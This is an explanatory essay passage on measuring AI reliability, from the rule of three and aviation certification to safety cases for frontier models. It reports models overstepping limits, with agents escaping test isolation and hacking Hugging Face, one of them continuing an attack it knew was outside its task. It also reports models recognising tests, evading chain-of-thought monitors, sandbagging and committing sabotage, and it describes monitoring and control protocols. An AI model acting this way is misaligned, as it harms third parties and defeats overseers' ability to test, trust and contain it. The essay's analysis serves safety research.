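The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this. To be confident of fewer than one failure a day, testers would need to run three times as many tests as the system has daily uses, without a single failure. One failure among the tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

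Certifying that a finished model fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes 30,000 clean tests, far fewer than a generalisation bound would need.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when computers began to fly aircraft. A common requirement for airliners is that each kind of catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flying hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the number as a target of one accident in 10 million hours, divided among about 100 kinds of failure that could each cause a fatal accident.

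By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

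They also checked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell by a factor of about four with each bug removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding just the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging gives diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth fixing. The paper cites a study of large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each such bug is negligible on its own, but a system with thousands of them could fail every few years.

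They also give a simple rule for prediction. If a system has run for some time without failing, and we have no other evidence about it, it has a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. Anyone who is confident after such a short test that the system will run for a billion hours without failing must have been confident before the test.

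A developer's good record can supply some of that confidence, but not much. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and we knew nothing about the method at the start, the estimated chance that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance of failure is still one in twelve. The calculation also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

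### Self-driving cars

For self-driving cars, the target is much less strict, because human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even so, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

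A real fleet will probably cause some deaths, and measuring its death rate takes longer. To estimate a rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Measuring the death rate of safer cars with the same precision would take even longer, because deaths would be rarer.

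Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the rate for human drivers. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles without one would show that the injury rate is acceptable, but a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate.

The calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one contributor objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, which already give some confidence in its safety. He and his colleagues therefore ask how far driving raises that initial confidence. This is a more realistic way to combine the evidence, but it requires grounds for the initial confidence, which in aviation come largely from understanding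 the design.

### How aviation fills the gap

Aviation regulators set design rules instead of requiring 340,000 years of testing. The FAA, the US regulator, tells designers in its guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) to assume that any single part can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is. The aircraft should still be able to fly on and land safely after such a failure. Designers should also assume combinations of failures, unless they can show that a combination is extremely improbable. To meet these rules, designers combine methods such as high-quality parts, backup systems, and isolation to stop one failure from causing another.

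Backups can make a system more reliable than engineers can verify by testing, even when they can test the reliability of each part. Suppose three computers vote on every decision, and each is wrong once in a million decisions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is about 3 × (10^−6)², or three in a trillion. At one decision a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours.

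Independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware that wears out, because engineers can give the computers separate power supplies and keep them physically apart, but it is a poor one for design mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would imply. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that inputs that are difficult for one programming team are often difficult for others. If the errors of the three voting computers coincided as much as possible, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as 1%, instead of about one in 100 million. Showing by experiment that joint failures are rare enough would again take far too long.

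Software certification therefore relies on rules for developing and checking the software. The avionics standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical failure rate for software, because no available method could estimate one with enough confidence. Instead, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must link each function of the software to a written requirement and test that requirement. Littlewood and Strigini think such good practice gives far less assurance than the numerical targets demand.

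Another solution is to avoid needing such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear plants did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from separate equipment. Johnson and Butler recommend in *Design for Validation* that a system's reliability not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure.

These methods require engineers to know what the parts do and how they affect one another. A neural network's developers did not assign a function to each weight, and nobody can trace a large model's behaviour back to a list of requirements. Copies of the same model would not work as backups, because they would share every weakness. A different model might not work either, since pictures that fool one network often fool others. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 uses, and a second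 model that checks its answers misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the errors are independent, a harmful answer gets through once in 10 million uses. The rate could remain one in 10,000 if the second model misses the same kinds of answer that the chatbot gets wrong.

Aviation regulators are still working out what to require of AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026, it extended its concept paper to reinforcement learning and advanced automation. By September, it had not responded to public comments on the proposed rules, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

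### Why clean tests mean less for language models

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Language models have too many uses for anyone to be sure of this. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, but the tests left out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the model fails on 5% of those requests. At 100 million uses a day, it fails 50,000 times a day, which is more than the upper limit of 30,000 given by the rule. Models that misbehave only in certain contexts, such as the one fine-tuned on poisonous seafood recipes, could be extreme cases of this problem.

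The tests also have to be independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and produce 100 slightly different versions of each, the model may respond to all the versions of a scenario in the same way. Their 10,000 tests could then establish little more than 100 independent tests would, for which the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

The limit also depends on recognising every failure. If the person or program grading the answers notices only half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles to 6/n. This matters for subtly bad medical advice, which is much harder to spot than a car crash.

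The system must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers can trust the repaired program only after another long run. Developers often fine-tune models after testing them, and the insecure-code experiment showed that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Strictly, the count of clean tests should restart at zero after each change.

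Randomly chosen tests, however many are run, can't give a useful limit on how often an attacker will succeed, because attackers search for the rare prompts that work and can then reuse and share them.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a steel rod, which behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a bridge, a language model may respond differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

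However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. If so, the rates in real use could be higher than 0.4% and 0.3%.

Test recognition can greatly raise the limit that the rule of three places on a model's failure rate. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests then provide evidence about real use, so the limit rises to 0.3%, or 300,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, even a billion clean results provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Written reasoning is an imperfect way to measure how often a model recognises tests, because the model could respond to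 signs of a test without mentioning them.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Counting failures wastes information, because a prompt that produced a harmless answer may have come close to producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures that have not yet happened. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

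A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it will show a given harmful behaviour. Testers can estimate this by sampling many answers to the prompt. They can also calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Even prompts that the model nearly always refuses often have a small chance of eliciting the behaviour.

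The researchers then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as they try more prompts. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n prompts. They assume that

−ln Q(n) = c / n^k

where c and k are constants. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score used a formula of the same form, with computation in place of the number of prompts. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel distribution. On a suitable scale, its tail is a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it.

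In an invented example, the highest elicitation probability is 10^−8 among 100 prompts and 10^−6 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If every tenfold increase in prompts has the same effect, the forecast is:

| Prompts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

The testers would probably have seen no harmful answers from their 1,000 prompts, yet they could predict that a million prompts would include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 300 tries.

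To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, that share rose to 86%.

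Some errors were much larger. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. This matters for safety because underestimates give developers false confidence.

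The new method's advantage was larger in forecasting the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method's by a factor of at least 2,000.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers each prompt once. That chance can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, about ten answers will be harmful, even though a tester would probably consider any one of the prompts safe.

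The method also worked reasonably well on ordinary use. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts (standing instructions for a particular job) and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On individual questions, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the small sample had made the misaligned choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in practice.

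### What the forecast assumes about the tail

The only assumption behind the rule of three is that untested prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues learn more from the same number of tests by also assuming that the most dangerous prompts continue a trend visible in less dangerous ones. Their results support this assumption for requests about particular substances, where many prompts are variations on the same idea.

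The trend may not hold if the worst failures have a different cause from the rest. Suppose one prompt in a million contains an unusual phrase that makes a fine-tuned model misbehave every time. A sample of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly not include the phrase, and its effect cannot be predicted from the other prompts' elicitation probabilities. Flood forecasts have the same weakness, since records of floods caused by rain cannot be used to predict what will happen if a dam bursts.

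Even without such a break, ten points determine a line only roughly. If the true factor in the invented example is 0.85 instead of 0.75, the highest elicitation probability among a million prompts is about 0.0002 instead of 0.003. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which prompts are sampled, and they would like to add uncertainty estimates.

Their experiments increased the number of prompts at most a thousandfold. They think the method could extend to billions of prompts, because this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and checking such a forecast would be prohibitively expensive. They also tested only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers, and they assumed that the prompts in testing and in use come from the same source. A model that recognises tests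 would violate that assumption in a different way, because the same prompt could have one elicitation probability in a test and another in use.

### Proposals for better measurement

In *Flying blind into the AI age* (September 2026), Osborne and Barez called for the urgent development of better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Older work on software suggests what such tools would have to measure. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to describe the stress that an environment puts on a program, so reliability measured in one setting could not be used to calculate reliability in another. Language models have the same problem. If developers could measure how far a new use differs from their tests, they could at least say where the test results stop applying.

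Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by drawing test prompts from past use or a small public trial. These tests would be more representative and probably harder for a model to recognise, although people will still find new uses for a model after its release. The researchers also propose measuring elicitation probabilities during use, so that developers can update the forecast and estimate how much longer the risk will stay low. This monitoring could give warning of a failure that gradually becomes likely as use grows, but it might not reveal a failure with a hidden trigger until the failure happens.

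## Safety cases for frontier models

Even if a model passes its tests, deciding whether to release it requires an argument from the test results to a conclusion about real use. Engineers in older industries call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to write similar documents for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several incidents that year exposed weak points in the documents' assumptions.

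### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement of what will not happen, in which setting and for how long. The evidence consists of test results, records and calculations. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including the assumptions it depends on.

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use an AI coding assistant for 20,000 tasks over three months, and its main worry is that the assistant will send confidential code to outsiders. A short safety case might look like this:

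| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance of a leak during the three months is below about 1% |
| Argument | A leak happens only if the assistant attempts one and the network filter lets it through |
| Evidence | The assistant attempted no leaks in 3,000 test tasks, and the filter stopped all 6,000 leaks that testers attempted |

The rule of three puts the assistant's rate of attempted leaks below 0.1% of tasks and the filter's miss rate below 0.05% of attempts. Multiplying these limits gives at most one leak in two million tasks, or at most a 1% chance of a leak over 20,000 tasks.

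The assumptions are harder to defend than the arithmetic. The test tasks must resemble the real ones, the testers must attack the filter as cleverly as the assistant would, and the two failures must be independent. Suppose the real network contains a route around the filter that the test network lacked, and the assistant uses it in one task out of 10,000. The company should then expect two leaks in three months, even though every test was clean.

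### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out how a developer could argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer describes the systems and their setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model's weights. It then assesses each part of the system alone and finally the ways in which the parts could cause harm together. The aim is to show that the probability of catastrophe is below a set level, for example 0.1%. Four kinds of argument can support this:

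| Argument | What the developer has to show | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even without restrictions | Tests of dangerous abilities |
| Control | The model could not cause the harm under the restrictions in place | Attacks on the safeguards by a red team |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but reliably won't | Tests of behaviour, and a reason to think the results carry over to new situations |
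| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | Evidence that the advisers are capable and trustworthy |

Inability and control arguments rest mainly on tests. To test for inability, a red team lists ways to cause the harm and designs tasks that anyone would have to master first. If the model still fails these tasks after the developer fine-tunes it on them, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability. But users may later find a better method or build better software around the model, so the developer must also argue that its red team is about as resourceful as they are. Tests for a control argument work the same way, but with the safeguards on. The developer assumes that the model will try to cause as much harm as it can, so the argument doesn't depend on knowing what the model is inclined to do.

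A trustworthiness argument needs more than tests, because a model may misbehave only on rare inputs or in situations the tests left out. Clymer and colleagues suggest two additional kinds of evidence. A developer could show that the model isn't pretending to behave well while it waits for a chance to misbehave. Or the developer could show that the model internally represents whether its actions are safe, and read that representation. They expect both approaches to need fundamental research advances, and current interpretability tools explain too little of a large model for either one. Deference has the same problem, because it requires a trustworthiness argument for the advisers.

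Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on arguments based on inability, then on those based on control, trustworthiness and deference as models become more capable. Developers will therefore lose the arguments that tests can support and depend on ones that need theory. Of the 16 arguments they rated, none got full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems. Three of the best were monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning, and experimenting on models built to resemble the one in question.

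In its early work on safety cases, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, likewise held that existing models could not pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests of their abilities were enough. It wrote sketches of safety cases to identify uncertainties, and warned readers not to expect the sketches to provide high confidence. It also doubted how much a formal structure would help, because most of the important details would depend on scientific debate about experiments. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, are more critical, and argue that safety cases for frontier AI have departed from the methods of established industries.

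The institute also contributed to Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), about models that hide their abilities and aims while pursuing goals of their own. Developers could argue that a model can't scheme, that it can't do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would stop it. The first two are inability arguments, which no longer hold once a model becomes capable enough.

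Developers can also use safety cases in day-to-day decisions. In an example from UK AISI, someone posts a way to bypass a model's safeguards on social media. The developer's staff check the safety case to see whether it already accounts for this or whether they need stronger safeguards.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. Its main argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims. One is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern trustworthiness, including the claim that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic. Others concern control. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment, so the case depends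 heavily on models not having it.

Four weaker findings support the "very unlikely" verdict, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of the training Anthropic used, and an assessment of the finished models. Combining evidence like this is reasonable if the sources are independent. If each finding cuts the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81. But if a model could hide its misalignment from every test Anthropic has, several of the findings could be wrong for the same reason, and the combined effect might be little more than a factor of three.

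Anthropic lists some ways it could be wrong. It may underestimate models' covert capabilities, how often models recognise tests, and how hard it is to find misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Models' abilities and inclinations may also change suddenly with scale.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of its most capable general-access model as very low. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that its developer publishes at release.) On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The cards' summaries give the rating in words, so readers can't tell how much the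 estimated probability changed. Anthropic deserves credit for raising the rating, but its more confident assessment a few weeks earlier had not anticipated the incidents.

The rating was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September. For biological and chemical weapons, the card makes an inability argument. It concludes that the model could help someone make known weapons but not develop novel ones, because it has several of the weaknesses that ruled this out for Mythos 5.1. The argument about automated AI research also rests on inability. Anthropic's internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and the model is far from replacing the company's researchers.

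Such judgements are getting harder to base on tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was relying on impressions instead. A test is saturated when models score too high for the results to distinguish them.

The main evidence on Claude Opus 5.5's trustworthiness is an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it got the best score of any model so far, and that outside organisations including METR tested it before release. But when it worked as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

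Some of the audit's scenarios also failed to pass as real. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the models for signs that they were treating a scenario as a test and that this affected a choice they made. They found such signs in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction.

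The correction could be small. If Opus 5.5 behaved perfectly in those 36% of scenarios and misbehaved in 1% of the others, the audit would show a rate of 0.64% instead of 1%. The correction would be much larger if the researchers' tools missed many cases of recognition, or if the model recognised the most serious scenarios most often, since those matter most to a claim about catastrophe.

### GPT-6 Astra and its written reasoning

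OpenAI could not base its safety case for GPT-6 Astra on inability to hack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the model's release on 3 September, states that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The case for release therefore had to rest on safeguards and the model's good behaviour.

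One important safeguard is to monitor the model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. A second AI system reads this text and raises an alarm if, for example, the model writes that it plans to cheat. OpenAI calls a model monitorable if a monitor can reliably detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. This monitoring works without a theory of the network, but only if the text reveals the considerations that led to the action. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

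OpenAI's Astra model is much less monitorable than its predecessors, according to passages from its system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on capability tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. The test result also weakens inability arguments, because the model can appear less capable than it is. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

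OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of cases, while Astra misbehaves in 0.9% and the monitor catches half. The share of flagged tasks would fall from 0.9% to 0.45%, even though behaviour had barely improved. The monitors also check what a model does, which is harder to disguise than what it writes, and OpenAI has other tests that point to better alignment. Still, a fall in monitorability also makes the evidence of good behaviour less certain.

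Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass signals through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Several experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They said it did not necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

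### Which assumptions failed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had assumed that the isolation would hold. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models also ran without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies during tests.

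Developers switch safeguards off because a test can show that a model is unable to do something only if nothing restricts it. But this means they run their most capable models with the fewest restrictions when they know least about them. The isolation is then the only protection, and in this case the developers were testing the models' skill at breaking through such barriers.

The agents' reasoning was readable. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote one agent that acknowledged the attack was outside its task, then decided to continue because the task seemed impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same. Monitorability therefore offers protection only if a person or program reads the reasoning in time. The agents' influence on one another also supports Clymer and colleagues' advice to assess how systems interact.

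OpenAI responded by monitoring far more of its models' activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal signals at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computation being monitored.

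OpenAI then replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weak evidence that the system would catch other incidents, because its designers already knew what this one looked like.

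A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. Isolation had failed again, but the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported in November. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system helps only after somebody has noticed the problem, so a model that could do serious damage within minutes of escaping might still do it before anyone gave the order.

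The checks worked earlier in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Tests can evidently stop a release when a fault shows up often enough, but they do not measure how many faults went undetected.

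### Safety cases for training

The July agents did their damage during testing, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

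The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the guidelines, which cover training methods, isolation and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its chain of thought, because training could then reward reasoning that merely looks innocent, and the model might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to read.

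OpenAI's rules also require a dissent report, in which a colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to reply, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish its findings. The dissent report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues propose reviewers read alongside the safety case, as a court hears both sides. In OpenAI's version, however, the people who write and review both documents all work for the company.

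Most of these rules, like aviation's rules for developing software, would be sensible whatever turns out to be true about neural networks. They make mistakes less likely but don't provide an estimate of the remaining risk. By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

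### What law and certification require

No major law on AI requires a developer to explain how its model works. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters passes that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

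The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to a safety case. Developers who sign it explain in writing why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin they have allowed and when their reasoning would no longer hold. The code leaves developers to work out how to measure this margin for a language model, and there is no settled method.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the Act and California's frontier AI law. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. The July incident suggests that internal use deserves at least as much attention as released models.

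Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. This would help, because outsiders otherwise have to rely on the company's account. But an auditor has no better theory than the developer for judging whether a model that passes those tests is safe.

The European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning comes closest to requiring theory. An applicant has to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data cover them, and give quantified guarantees of how well the model will generalise. This is feasible for a small network, such as one that recognises runways from a camera in specified weather. Even the first requirement is difficult for a chatbot, because nobody can list the conditions in which people will use it.

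### The comparison with drugs

Medicine seems to offer a precedent for approving things that nobody can explain. Doctors have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder and paracetamol to relieve pain for decades, and researchers still debate how both drugs work. Regulators approve a drug if trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism.

Trials also leave rare harms undetected. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a certain side effect, the rule of three gives only 95% confidence that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. A side effect with a rate of one in 10,000 would probably not appear in the trial, but would harm about 100 of the first million patients. Regulators accept this risk because doctors report problems after approval, and regulators can then change the instructions or withdraw the drug.

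The comparison with drugs shows that ignorance of the mechanism need not rule out approval, but it is less helpful to AI developers in other respects. A tablet from the pharmacy contains the same substance as the tablets in the trial, whereas developers change their models after testing and people build new software around them. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do. Even without knowing how a drug works, pharmacologists can measure the dose and the concentration in the blood, and so can keep patients well below the level that proved harmful in studies. Engineers can use the stress in a steel rod in a similar way, but there is no equivalent measurement for a language model.

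Drugs and models also cause harm differently. A drug's side effects mostly occur one patient at a time, in people who agreed to take it. Copies of a model share every flaw, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it in every copy at once. The victims may never have used the model or agreed to any risk, and Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

Drug approval also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A company can't sell a new drug until it has satisfied an independent regulator, usually with randomised trials for a named condition. If frontier models should be held to the same standard, they should need independent approval before release, which is more than the AI Act or California's law requires.

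### Who should have to prove what

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, want developers of the most powerful systems to show a quantified limit on the risk before proceeding. Both helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and they take as their model industries such as nuclear power, where operators must calculate the chance of a serious accident before they may run a plant. On this view, a developer who can't produce such a number should not proceed.

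The practical objection is that nobody can produce a credible number for a general-purpose chatbot, so the rule would effectively ban new frontier models indefinitely. Supporters can accept a ban, since the difficulty of showing that a model is safe is hardly a reason to assume it is. A more serious worry is that developers who are legally required to give a number would base it on weak assumptions. The coding assistant's 1% figure, for example, was precise but would be wrong if the real network had an unfiltered route.

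Supporters of staged release reply that real use reveals failures no one thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and restored limited access.

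Whether staged release is adequate depends on how much harm the failures do. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses. An internal stage of 10,000 uses has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, while a public stage of a million uses will produce about ten failures. If each failure is a badly written email, the developer discovers the fault with little harm done. If each could shut down a hospital's network, the public stage could reveal the fault by causing the kind of disaster that staged release is meant to prevent. Staged release is therefore a good policy for harms that are visible and reversible. The case for requiring a bound before release is strongest for harms that are hard to detect and can't be undone.

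Developers have moved somewhat towards accepting the burden of proof. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by 1 December OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were proposing that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI has found harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

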